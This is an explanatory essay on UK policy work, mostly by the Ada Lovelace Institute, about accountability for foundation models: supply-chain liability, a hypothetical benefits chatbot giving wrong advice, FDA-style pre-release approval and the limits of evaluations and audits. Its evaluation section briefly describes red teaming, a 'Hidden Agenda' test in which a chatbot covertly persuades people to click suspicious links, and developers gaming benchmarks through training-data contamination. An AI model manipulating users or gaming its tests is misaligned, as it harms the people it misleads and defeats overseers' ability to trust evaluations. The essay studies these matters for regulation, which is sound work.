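# Imogen Parker and the Ada Lovelace Institute on foundation model accountability

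## Parker, the institute and who is responsible along the AI supply chain

The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent British research body that studies how data and artificial intelligence affect people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research, set it up in early 2018 and funds it. The foundation's partners in setting it up were three learned societies (the British Academy, the Royal Society and the Royal Statistical Society), the Alan Turing Institute, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the trade association techUK, Luminate and the Wellcome Trust. The institute's stated purpose is to make data and AI "work for people and society", and much of its output is policy advice about who holds power over the technology and who benefits from it.

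Imogen Parker helped to create the Ada Lovelace Institute while head of the Nuffield Foundation's programmes on justice, rights and digital society. *Imogen Parker*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, describes the role as strategic lead in developing the institute. Parker is now its Associate Director for society, justice and public services, according to the institute. Parker was previously acting head of policy research on citizens and democracy at the advice charity Citizens Advice, held a fellowship at the Institute for Public Policy Research, and worked with Baroness Kidron to found the children's digital rights charity 5Rights. Most of the work featured in the biography is about public bodies: how councils used data analytics, how the public sector buys AI, and what law should govern biometrics.

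Neither of the institute's two main 2023 texts on responsibility for AI credits Parker. Ian Brown, an internet regulation consultant and former principal scientific officer at the UK's digital ministry, wrote the June paper, *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023), with substantive contributions from Elliot Jones and Andrew Strait of the institute. Matt Davies wrote the July policy report, *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), with contributions from Michael Birtwistle and Octavia Reeve, though its recommended citation names only the institute.

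### The layers, and four ways to obtain a model

A foundation model is an AI model that can do many tasks. Its developer trains it on broad data, and others build products on it. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the usual example in 2023. The common term in EU debates is "general-purpose AI", which means much the same thing.

Davies divides the supply chain into layers. At the upstream end, one company gathers data at scale and another provides the processing power, or compute, for training. The developer designs and trains the model. A host, which may be the developer or a cloud company, offers it for download or through an interface. An application developer builds a product on it, and at the downstream end someone uses that product. One company can operate in several layers.

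A public body can get a foundation model in four ways, listed here roughly from most control to least. First, it can build a system in-house with its own staff, software and data. Brown regards this as the clearest case because one organisation controls the whole system and is responsible for it, but expects it mainly for specialised uses. It also works only while the people who understand the system stay. Second, the body can pay a supplier to build a system. The contract can specify who monitors for errors and who fixes them, but the buyer may have no one able to check the work. Third, it can use an API (application programming interface) to send queries to a model that runs on the provider's machines and that only the provider can change. Fourth, it can receive a model as a new feature of software it already uses, such as Microsoft Office or Google Workspace, so a council may acquire a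 foundation model without deciding to buy one.

### Placing responsibility among many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible, a difficulty scholars call the problem of many hands. Brown thinks AI makes it worse, because a small change by one firm can have large effects further down the supply chain, models keep changing, and companies guard the details as trade secrets. Brown also cites interviews by David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus with 27 AI practitioners, who readily acknowledged harms but almost always thought dealing with them was somebody else's job.

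Brown proposes four principles for regulators, which can be put as questions about each supply chain. What information can each firm supply? Who has an incentive to deal with a given risk, and how could a regulator create one? Who can deal with it most effectively? What can contracts settle, and where do they fail?

Responsibility depends mainly on who can act effectively. Brown illustrates this with the 1916 New York case *MacPherson v Buick*, in which the court held that the car maker had to test the components, since neither the buyer nor the local dealer had any real insight into how the car was made. By the same reasoning, a foundation model's developer should test the model for bias, because nobody downstream has the access to do so and one flaw can reach every product built on it. The organisation that deploys the product should handle human oversight and testing for its own setting,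 because it knows that setting. In Brown's example of a recruitment tool, the model developer and the firm that adapts the model for hiring must each test their own version for bias.

For this to work, developers and users have to share information. Brown wants developers to publish model cards and datasheets, which are standard descriptions of a model and of its training data. Users need a channel for reporting faults up the chain, and developers should warn them when a model changes. Firms should keep time-stamped copies of their systems so that an investigator can examine the version that caused the harm. Contracts can require suppliers to do much of this and specify who pays when a court awards damages.

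Brown acknowledged that publishing information does not make anyone act on it, that small buyers cannot negotiate with very large sellers, as the cloud market had already shown, and that many developers are outside the reach of UK regulators. OpenAI and Google had also just declined to describe the architecture and data of GPT-4 and Bard, citing competition and safety, so Brown wanted a legal duty to disclose.

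Responsibility depends partly on how a model is released. A developer that offers its model through an API can forbid certain uses, block them and watch for breaches, so Brown gives it more of the responsibility. That control is imperfect (researchers had got ChatGPT to write personalised scam emails), and customers cannot inspect the model. Anyone can download, examine and repair an openly released model, but the developer can no longer constrain what people do with it. Some licences prohibit harmful uses, but Brown is unsure that they prevent any. More of the responsibility therefore falls on whoever downloads and adapts the model.

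Brown is nonetheless reluctant to put heavy duties on open distribution, because sharing would continue in other countries and restrictions would slow research, including research into harms. American attempts to contain encryption software failed for similar reasons. This seems right but incomplete, because openness does not solve the problem of flaws from training. Every downloaded copy contains them, and a council may have full access to the model but no staff who could find them.

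Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, are more pessimistic, and Brown draws on their work. They argue that typically no single actor has overall control. Data flows between systems that separate companies own and run, and these systems produce the outcome together. The path can differ from one use to the next. For example, a service that detects a face may call a second service to identify it, which may trigger a third to raise an alert. Each company knows its direct partners and perhaps their partners, but cannot see past a point that the paper calls the accountability horizon. Developers know how they made the model but not where it ends up, and deployers are in the opposite position. A proper risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, and in many cases no one has both. They conclude that risk management, on which the EU's AI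 Act relies, arguably does not suit such chains.

Cobbe and colleagues also take a darker view of contracts than Brown, who treats them mainly as a way to share out responsibility, with a warning about bargaining power. They describe take-it-or-leave-it standard terms by which large providers keep the right to change or withdraw a service and disclaim liability for what happens through its use. They still want accountability, and would allocate it by looking at who does what for whom, with special attention to the few firms on which everyone else depends, in 2023 chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But they offer few remedies, and one of them, a duty on providers to check who their customers are and what they intend, reveals only a step or two of the chain. The two papers disagree mainly about how far information can travel along the chain if the law requires it to be passed on, and Brown's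 scheme depends on it travelling the whole way.

### A benefits chatbot gives wrong advice

In 2023 the institute commissioned the law firm AWO to test UK protections against three invented cases. In one, the Department for Work and Pensions uses a chatbot, built on a foundation model, to advise people applying for benefits. Suppose the bot tells a claimant that a few hours of paid work will not affect a payment. It does, and the claimant ends up in debt to the department. If one puts Brown's questions to each actor, the answers come out roughly like this:

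| Actor | Could have known | Could have prevented | Could put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The age and origin of its text | Little, beyond labelling both | The data for a later model |
| Compute supplier | Almost nothing about the content | Nothing specific to this error | Nothing |
| Model developer | From its own tests, that the model sometimes states false rules | Some errors, by better training, clear warnings or limits on use | The model, for every customer at once |
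| Host | Which customers use which version | Surprise changes, by giving notice of new versions | Access to an earlier version |
| Application developer | How the bot handles benefits questions, if it tested them | Many errors, by tying answers to current official rules | The bot itself; it can also report model faults upstream |
| Department | The rules, the claimants and the cost of a mistake | The whole episode, by testing first, keeping staff available or not launching | The claimant's debt, and the cases of others who got the same answer |
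| Claimant | Only what the bot said | Very little | Nothing alone; can complain or appeal |

The department bears the most responsibility because it knows the rules and the people, and it chose to let a chatbot give the advice. But if the model made the rule up, only the developer can correct the model, and the department can do little except report the fault and wait. The developer has nothing to fix if the chatbot relied on last year's guidance instead, and the claimant cannot tell which of these happened.

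AWO's findings, which Davies sets out in the July report, are most pessimistic about preventing harm. Data protection law probably would not prohibit the chatbot. Guidance for public bodies on using AI is not binding, and nobody monitors whether they follow it. Prevention depends on one regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, which is lenient with public bodies and which AWO thought "very unlikely" to step in. AWO also rated the claimant's chances of discovering and proving the error as poor.

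Redress looks better, because the claimant can appeal the benefit decision, apply to the department's voluntary scheme for maladministration and then go to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. AWO called this practical, though the scheme may not cover all the knock-on losses. An appeal route is also little use to someone who never learns that the advice was wrong. In another of AWO's cases, workers whose shifts were managed by an AI system had no practical route to redress. The chatbot case is therefore the worst of the three on prevention but not on redress.

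### What the institute asked for, and what the Lords heard

Davies was responding to a government white paper of March 2023, which gave existing regulators five principles for AI but no new powers and, at first, no legal duty to apply the principles. One of the report's 18 recommendations is that the government clarify the law on liability so that legal and financial risk falls proportionately along the chain. Contracts could do this in theory, but Davies argues that in practice market power pushes risk towards the smaller organisations downstream, which is also where Britain's AI businesses tend to be. This is the right problem to address, but the recommendation is thin because it does not say what share of the risk a developer should bear, or for which kinds of harm.

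The proposals on redress are more concrete. The government should review data protection and equality law, and legislate where people cannot get an adequate remedy. It should also pilot an AI ombudsman, a single point of contact that would take up complaints in sectors without an ombudsman and tell regulators what is going wrong. A national survey by the institute and the Alan Turing Institute found public appetite for something similar, with 59% saying that clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision would make them more comfortable with the technology.

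The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted regulators to have a statutory duty to apply the principles and to report to Parliament on progress. It asked ministers to explore giving regulators a common set of powers, including powers to demand information and to set requirements for developers before harm occurs. Regulators would also need far more money. AWO had judged it unrealistic to expect the data protection and equality regulators to protect people reliably with their existing powers and resources.

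Birtwistle, the institute's associate director for law and policy, put the case to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models on 17 October 2023. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Birtwistle accepted that regulating AI close to the point of use, where its effects depend on context, has many advantages, but said that very few regulators could scrutinise developers further up the supply chain. The medicines regulator could tell a developer that its model must not discriminate when used in a medical device, but could not secure the same change for the model's other users. Benefits administration, the setting of AWO's chatbot, had no dedicated regulator.

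The other witnesses agreed with part of this. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute said that a financial firm remains responsible for a chatbot it buys from a developer, but may be unable to check it properly if the developer withholds information. Katherine Holden of techUK, a founding partner of the institute, thought many regulators already had sufficient powers over language models but lacked capacity, and wanted a thorough review before anyone created new powers. Birtwistle replied that perhaps five or six regulators had sufficient powers but dozens of others did not. The institute had no settled view on whether a new body or the existing ones should do the upstream work.

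### Liability law in 2026

England and Wales still have no liability statute written for AI. In July 2025 the Law Commission, which recommends law reform there, said AI could cause harms for which no person is legally liable, as PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reported. In December the institute and AWO published a second analysis, this time of AI assistants. It found "no meaningful protection" in the law, as quoted in MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). In Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection from Chatbot Harms*, institute staff wrote that they had struggled to find an effective route to redress in any of four realistic scenarios.

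Seven months later the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) describes the Taskforce as a group of legal experts supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. Its statement does not bind any court. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce holds that existing law can largely cope. It expects contracts to remain the main way of dividing risk along the chain, and negligence to be the usual claim where no contract applies. Careless users of AI are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and developers of narrow applications may often owe a duty of care. Foundation model developers are less exposed when the harm comes from a downstream use that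 they could not foresee or that others tested badly.

Both conclusions can be right, because the Taskforce considered whether courts have principles they could apply, while AWO, at least in 2023, also considered whether a person could discover the harm, prove it and realistically enforce a claim. The Taskforce's account also supports part of Davies's worry. As SCL reports it, an organisation may be liable for a chatbot's misleading statements if it has adopted them, authorised them or held them out as its own. A department that offers a benefits bot under its own name comes close to that description, while the model's developer would have a fair chance of avoiding liability. If contracts allocate most of the liability, much of that allocation will depend on bargaining power.

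The reform now under consideration concerns strict liability, under which a consumer can claim for a defective product without proving fault. At present, this generally covers AI only inside a physical product. The Law Commission's *Product liability*, a consultation running from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, proposes to count software and AI systems as products and to presume a defect in some cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. It also proposes to clarify who is liable after someone substantially modifies a product, which matters for any firm that adapts a foundation model. Northern Ireland is due to adopt the EU's updated product liability rules by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product liability reform*, while the Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Even if its proposals become law, the benefits claimant might gain nothing, because the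 present regime compensates for personal injury and some property damage, and the headline proposals add psychiatric harm and lost data but not lost income.

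## Approval before release, modelled on US medical regulation

Brown wanted developers to test their models and tell others more about them. A stricter rule would bar developers from releasing a model until a regulator accepted the evidence that it is safe. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), Merlin Stein, a doctoral student at Oxford, and Connor Dunlop, the institute's EU public policy lead, argued for such a rule, with input from Andrew Strait. Parker does not appear in its credits.

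Their model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs and medical devices. Stein and Dunlop asked when FDA approvals reduce risk and how similar approvals might work for foundation models. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 20 people: nine from civil society, six experts on regulating medical software, three from leading AI labs and two who evaluate or audit AI. They left out international rules, the politics of the FDA and the use of AI in medicine, and did not try to settle whether the FDA's approach is the best one or whether AI needs its own agency. They acknowledged that the sample was small and that many interviewees may strongly favour the FDA model. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how the FDA works than of whether its methods would work for AI.

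### How the FDA handles a high-risk device

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes, and Stein and Dunlop draw on its rules for Class III, which are the strictest. This class covers devices that could do severe harm, and only about 2% of medical software falls into it. Their example of a Class III device is hypothetical software that finds a vein and guides a robotic arm to draw blood.

The developer first works out the product's risk class with the FDA, because the class determines how much evidence the developer must produce. It also starts keeping standardised records of its data, code and tests. Software like this usually skips the animal tests that a new drug would go through next. The FDA must approve a protocol, including the endpoints (the outcomes the trial will measure), before the developer tests the product on people. In the example, 15 clinics test the software on 50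 patients each, and the developer hopes to show 98% accuracy and shorter waits.

FDA staff then review the results. They may inspect the developer's records and premises, or consult a committee of outside experts, before approving the product or asking for more evidence. The decisions to allow a trial and to allow sales are both approval gates, points that a product cannot pass until the regulator accepts the evidence.

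The FDA continues to oversee a product after it goes on sale. The developer must report incidents, and the FDA keeps a database of them. In the example, the FDA also checks 1% of the patient data every six months, and after a reported incident it inspects the developer's premises and internal emails. If the product proves unsafe, the FDA can issue a recall. The developer doesn't need new approval for changes it described in advance, but must apply again for a new use.

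For medical software in general, the FDA puts more weight on monitoring after release than it does for drugs, and accepts more uncertainty at approval. This complicates the analogy, because foundation models are also software.

### The argument for a gate

Stein and Dunlop argue that foundation models are at least as complex as Class III medical devices, and more novel. The harm could be as severe, and one failure could affect far more people because the models are used across the economy. Nobody yet understands the risks well or can reliably reduce them. Developers know the most about their own models, but they have a much stronger reason to share that knowledge if a regulator can stop the sale. They conclude that the regulator should have that power, and that developers should have to show their models are safe, rather than civil society having to show they are harmful.

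The complexity and novelty are easy to accept, but the severity is less certain because the evidence for it comes from the interviews and from recent literature that includes developers' own warnings. The point about incentives seems the strongest, because it holds even if the risks turn out to be moderate. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, supports this point with the history of medicine, in which companies produced much of what is now known about drugs because they could not sell them otherwise.

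Uncertainty about the risks is a reason for scrutiny, but it also makes approval before release hard to administer, because a regulator cannot set a safety threshold for a danger that nobody knows how to measure. Stein and Dunlop accept this, and would begin with light requirements, asking for documents and the results of exploratory tests, then add thresholds as standards emerge. The FDA's powers also grew in stages. Congress legislated against mislabelled drugs in 1906, required evidence of safety in 1938 after an untested medicine had killed more than 100 people, and evidence of efficacy in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster.

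In its early years, the approval requirement would mostly force disclosure. The regulator could refuse a developer that had not done the tests, but would struggle to justify refusing one whose tests were thorough and inconclusive.

### Where risks start and where they spread

Stein and Dunlop decide where to place an approval gate by distinguishing the point where a risk originates from the point where it spreads beyond control. A gate works best between the two, when the risk can already be identified but can still be contained. This is fairly simple for a drug, because the danger reaches the public through sales, and the FDA can withhold permission to sell.

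The risks of a foundation model can arise or spread at several points. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write code for a phishing operation. The model learned to write code during training, but the risk may have arisen only when the developer released a version that accepts such requests. The risk could then spread through a public chatbot, an API, someone else's application or a leaked copy. Bias can originate in the training data, in how the developer cleaned it or in what users ask for.

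Stein and Dunlop put the main approval gate just before the developer makes the model widely available, since that is the most obvious point at which risks can spread. They also want existing sector regulators to run a second gate for high-risk uses, because other risks become visible only when the use is known. An energy regulator, for example, would still decide whether a company could use an approved model in a critical energy system, but would not have to examine the model from scratch.

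In the case of AWO's benefits chatbot, the main gate might stop a model that often invents rules, but only the second gate could stop a bot that relies on last year's guidance. It is not clear who would run the second gate, because benefits administration had no dedicated regulator when Birtwistle spoke to the Lords.

The 16 recommendations cover the rest of the supply chain as well:

| Layer | What Stein and Dunlop recommend |
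|---|---|
| Data and compute (2) | Developers notify regulators of large training runs, and compute suppliers help to monitor them; developers document their models and datasets |
| Foundation model (5) | An approval gate before release; third-party audits and possibly controlled trials; ways to detect AI-generated output; notice of planned changes; a channel for complaints |
| Application (2) | Sector regulators approve high-risk uses; providers tell people which model a product uses |
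| After release (7) | An AI ombudsman; reports of incidents and near misses; duties to restrict or withdraw harmful models; duties on hosts to remove or flag them; powers to investigate; funding to match other safety regulators; clearer liability |

Powers to investigate may matter as much as the power to withhold approval, because without them a regulator would see only what a company chose to submit. The FDA can demand trial data and inspect a company's records. Stein and Dunlop want AI regulators to have similar powers over developers and deployers, including visits to their premises. They also want protection for whistleblowers.

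Withdrawal is harder to adopt from medical regulation because a developer cannot retrieve copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Stein and Dunlop leave open whether recalling foundation models is feasible.

All this would be expensive. They give as benchmarks the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, which has revenue of £140m and over 1,000 staff, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which has about £90m and 700 staff. The FDA had a budget of about $8bn in 2023, around half of it from compulsory fees on companies. Stein and Dunlop favour such fees because they protect a regulator from political cuts. AI Now is more wary, because the FDA negotiates its fees with the industry and reports back on how it spends them, which gives companies leverage. A levy that companies could not renegotiate would partly address both concerns.

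### What a regulator would be approving

Stein and Dunlop identify three weaknesses of the FDA that an AI regulator might inherit. One is that a multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies. They point to the European Medicines Agency, which offers small and medium-sized applicants advice and reduced fees, and whose approval rate for them rose from 40% in 2016 to 89% in 2020.

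The FDA also focuses on risks to life and can miss harms such as discrimination. Some medical software has wrongly estimated Black patients' needs because it based its estimates on past spending on care. The proposed remedies, including impact assessments and public monitoring, are less developed than the plan for approval before release.

The FDA depends on industry for expertise. Stein and Dunlop report that about a quarter of the agency's advisory committee members had conflicts of interest, though the article they cite dates from 2008. They want independent experts who declare their interests publicly. This assumes that enough such experts work outside the AI labs.

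AI Now disagrees about where approval belongs and, after consulting specialists in AI and drug regulation, concluded that it fits applications best, because a regulator can test whether an application is safe and whether it works. Without knowing all the uses of a base model in advance, nobody can list all its harms. The FDA also weighs harm against benefit, and a general-purpose model has no single benefit to measure. A regulator could check how often a chatbot answers questions about welfare benefits correctly, but would have no obvious equivalent test for the underlying model. AI Now would require documentation of base models at a minimum, and suggests looking to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system.

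Stein and Dunlop reasonably reply that scrutiny of applications comes too late to address flaws in the model itself, an argument close to Brown's case for testing by the developer. The practical difference is also smaller than it looks, because their approval process would at first require mainly documents and exploratory tests, and AI Now wants the documents too. The remaining dispute is whether a regulator should be able to refuse a base model.

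Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist whose history of the FDA is cited by Stein and Dunlop, instead asked what conditions approval needs. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary essay that discusses the institute's proposal, Carpenter (2024) defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. The combination gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would. It also gives them a reason to behave well, since the same regulator will judge their next product.

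A drug regulator can identify the product and its maker, and can see which tests were done and their results. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), a later version of the essay, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI (the most advanced models) meets these conditions. A drug is a fixed molecule, but people can fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. An unapproved drug also does little harm on the shelf, while someone could steal and use an unreleased model.

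Measuring the risk is harder still. Carpenter uses a simple model from insurance, in which the total harm by time t is

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of incidents by time t, and each Y is the harm from one incident. If incidents arrive at an average rate λ, and the harm from each has the same average and does not depend on how many there are, the expected total harm is λt multiplied by the average harm per incident. For liver damage from a drug, researchers can estimate both the rate and the average harm from long experience. For frontier AI they have little basis for estimating either, and some of the worst incidents may be of a kind that nobody has thought of.

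Carpenter and Ezell allow that the conditions for approval might be met later. Carpenter suggests that regulators could begin with registration and incident reporting and learn from the results. Carpenter's suggestion is close to Stein and Dunlop's gradual approach but does not include the veto.

The veto may be worth having, though, because companies have less reason to cooperate once they are selling the product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A regulator that approves a model on the promise of later evidence could face similar delays. Financial regulation is not obviously a safer guide either, since the stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not allow for a severe enough fall in house prices.

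Carpenter also thinks approval is more feasible when there are few producers to monitor. Stein and Dunlop see having so few producers as a problem, and worry that the cost of approval would cause it.

### Delay, small firms and free speech

In 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering requiring that advanced models be "proven safe" before release, like drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay responding to Hassett, argues against this. The FDA approved propranolol, a beta blocker, three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials get blamed for approving a harmful drug but seldom for approving a drug late, so they have a reason to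 be too cautious. Delaying a general-purpose model would delay all its beneficial uses at once.

This objection is serious, and the FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide does not refute it, because one good refusal is little evidence of how much harm many slow approvals do. AI Now would reply that regulators cannot judge the harm of a delay without evidence of a model's benefits, which they currently lack.

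The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that a model often stays current. The comparison is misleading, because the drug figure covers everything from discovery to registration, which is far more than the FDA's review. But the length of a review is still a real problem. If a model stays current for a year, a six-month review uses up half of that time.

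The FDA speeds up the process by approving some changes in advance and offering a shorter route for devices that resemble ones already on the market. A problem with the shorter route, Stein and Dunlop report, is that each device may resemble its predecessor even though the latest has drifted far from the original. Successive versions of a foundation model could drift in the same way.

Startups, university labs and open-source developers would also find approval harder to afford than large companies would. Stein and Dunlop partly agree, and suggest lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users. That helps competition, but the number of users is a poor guide to some dangers, because a model that could help someone make a weapon is dangerous even if only one of its users is malicious.

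The essay's constitutional objection is that AI systems produce speech, so requiring government permission to release them may be an unlawful prior restraint under the First Amendment. AI Now had anticipated such difficulties and suggested that a rule triggered by a product's sale might be safer than one triggered by its marketing. Duties to disclose facts may also survive a legal challenge that would defeat a power to block release. The First Amendment does not apply in Britain, so the institute's proposal for UK regulators would not face this obstacle.

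### What governments have done since

The White House soon distanced itself from Hassett's remark. Sriram Krishnan, its outgoing AI adviser, said in July that it would not require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). But in October Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, called for an approval system like the FDA's, as Shibu reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026).

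In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government promised to seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. That December, Parker wrote a column about the gap between public opinion and the government on AI regulation. AI Now mentions an American survey from January 2022, before ChatGPT's release, in which 52% supported a regulator approving certain AI systems in advance.

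The EU has gone furthest, though its AI Act does not require developers to get the European Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give downstream firms the information they need to understand a model's capabilities and limits. Openly licensed models are exempt from these documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating a model itself, restricting it or withdrawing it from the market, and fining its developer. These rules give Stein and Dunlop much of what they wanted on documentation and investigation.

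Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed in November 2026 that the US require outside testing and give the government power to block risky training. This would let the government intervene much earlier than Stein and Dunlop proposed, since at the training stage they asked only for notice of large runs and information about them. A good reason to act earlier is that requiring approval at release does nothing about a model that is stolen from the developer, or one that the developer uses internally to build its successor.

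But evidence is scarcest before training, because nobody can yet test the finished model. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is sceptical of new AI rules but finds it more practical, at least in principle, to make labs evaluate internal models before using them to develop new ones. Lorica still asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. Stein and Dunlop would give both jobs to a regulator advised by independent experts, but the regulator would still need tests good enough to justify a refusal.

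## What evaluations and audits can show, and who gets access to models

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), Elliot Jones, Mahi Hardalupas and William Agnew asked how far regulators could rely on the foundation model tests that existed in early 2024. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 people: four from AI developers, four from independent evaluators, six academics, a consultant and someone from a government body. Andrew Strait also contributed, but Parker is not credited.

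The interviewees did not agree on what counts as an evaluation. Some meant only tests of a model and its outputs, while others included studies of what happens when people use it. Most thought of an audit as something wider, which could also cover how a company develops and governs its models. Jones and colleagues take the broad view of evaluation and name five methods:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
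|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of questions or tasks | A score that people can compare across models |
| Red teaming | Attempts by people, or by other models, to make the model misbehave | Examples of failures and of what triggers them |
| Bug or bias bounty | A reward for outsiders who find flaws | Reports of individual flaws |
| Human interaction evaluation | People using the system for a task | Measures of its effect on them, such as how often they follow bad advice |
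| System-level evaluation | Data on jobs, energy use or other conditions around the system | Estimates of economic, social or environmental effects |

In one benchmark for bias, evaluators tell a model that a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, then ask which was the secretary. The text doesn't give the answer, so a model that consistently chooses the woman is probably relying on a stereotype. For a red-teaming exercise, the Royal Society asked 40 postgraduates in health and climate science to play roles such as a profiteer and try to make a model produce disinformation. In a human interaction test called Hidden Agenda, a chatbot secretly tries to persuade people to do something unwise, such as clicking a suspicious link, and researchers measure the share who do.

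Benchmarks and red teaming were by far the most common evaluation methods. Benchmarks are popular largely because they are cheap and easy to automate. Red teaming suits chatbots better because testers can adapt as the conversation develops, but it needs scarce experts and the results are hard to compare. Jones and colleagues found very few direct tests of whether people rely too much on a model's answers, which is one of the main things a department would need to know before launching a benefits chatbot.

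### Why a good result proves little

Thirteen of the 16 interviewees agreed that evaluations can show that a model is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe. A failed test gives an example of something harmful the model can do, while a pass means only that the evaluator did not find one with the method used. A pass is more reassuring when the evaluator has searched thoroughly.

Following researchers at the evaluator Apollo Research, Jones and colleagues distinguish between what a system could do with any tools, what it can do with the tools it has now, and what it tends to do. Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities try to draw them out with better prompts, extra training or added tools. This may show that a model can write a convincing phishing email, but not how often it would do so when asked. A benchmark with plain prompts can miss abilities that appear once a customer connects the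 model to a search engine.

Results also carry over poorly to real use. A model that passes a bar exam may do badly on other legal problems, or on the same problems in a different format. Small changes in wording can change a score, and a customer who fine-tunes a model can undo its safeguards without meaning to. Even a good test of truthfulness by the developer would reveal little about whether a chatbot gives sound advice on part-time earnings and benefits. One academic thought deployers in high-stakes settings should run their own tests because relevant results from others seldom exist. This supports Brown's view that developers and deployers must each test their own version.

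Tests are also easy to game. The questions may have been in a model's training data, by accident or because the developer wanted a better score. A developer can also choose tests it expects to pass or an evaluator it expects to be lenient. Jones and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen fitting 11 million vehicles with software that cheated on emissions tests. A regulator could keep its tests secret, as AISI, the UK's state evaluator of advanced AI, does with the details of its methods, but then the public could not check them. Secrecy seems justified to protect the questions, though it's harder to justify for the standard a model has to meet.

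Developers mostly decided who could test a model, which version testers saw and when. Evaluators who already had relationships with developers got better access, which may have made them less independent. New models came out every few months, so an evaluation could be out of date by the time it was finished. Even a good test did not guarantee a response. One interviewee at a developer said some companies were wilfully ignorant, avoiding evaluations so that nobody could hold them responsible for the results.

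There was no agreed standard for running a test, reporting it or deciding what score was good enough. Six interviewees were pessimistic about ever setting meaningful tests and thresholds outside narrow uses, while three thought it hard but possible. Jones and colleagues also think it is possible, provided that governments and companies pay for the research.

They also rank the ways regulators could use evaluations by how ready the tests are for each. The tests are most ready for exploring risks, less ready for investigating a particular model or company, and least ready for licensing. This is awkward for the institute, which had proposed an approval gate the year before, but it does not defeat the proposal, because Stein and Dunlop wanted audits and documents as well as test scores. It does suggest that a regulator should be slow to set a pass mark, and would have a stronger case for refusing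 a model because of a specific danger it had investigated.

Most of the recommendations respond to these problems. Regulators should say what they need to know, so that evaluators can build tests for particular settings, and people affected by AI should help design them. Public funders should support research into how models work and into tests whose results depend less on wording. Governments should set up certification for third-party evaluators and give them a legal right of access to models, and regulators should be able to block unsafe releases. Evaluations would still be only one protection among several, alongside binding codes of practice, incident reports and monitoring after release.

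The trade press was receptive. ITPro's headline, *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, was harsher than the paper warrants, since Strait told the outlet that evaluations were "worth investing in". UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* gave more weight to the recommendations. ITPro repeated the paper's argument without quoting any developer or evaluator in reply.

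### Independent audits before government use

In *Foundation models in the public sector* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute had already proposed a way for government to get better evidence about the systems it uses. The proposal drew on a three-layered audit that Jakob Mökander and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, designed in 2023. A governance audit examines whether the provider has clear lines of accountability and sound quality control. A model audit tests the model's performance, robustness, security and truthfulness. An application audit checks whether a product is lawful, then how it affects users, groups and the environment.

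Findings from each layer are meant to inform the others. For the benefits chatbot, a model audit might find that the model tends to produce made-up rules when its confidence is low. The application auditor would then know to ask the chatbot about obscure benefits, and would also check whether it was using this year's guidance. The governance audit would examine any change the developer had made to the model without telling the department.

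In October 2023 the institute proposed that government require an independent audit of every foundation model system before using it. The rule would cover central and local government, and systems that public bodies build as well as those they buy. Suppliers would have to comply to win contracts, auditors would get steady work, and government would gather evidence for a wider legal duty later. Public bodies would ideally publish each audit through the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), the UK's public register format for algorithmic tools in government.

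The institute raised five objections to its own proposal. One is that audits can miss risks, partly because a test of "truthfulness" is only as good as the definition behind it. The institute concedes this, and its call for monitoring after launch partly addresses it. It also concedes that audits cannot settle political choices. Suppose a new system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly flags fewer people overall, but more of them come from one group. An audit can reveal the shift, but somebody else has to decide whether it is acceptable. The institute would involve the public in that decision.

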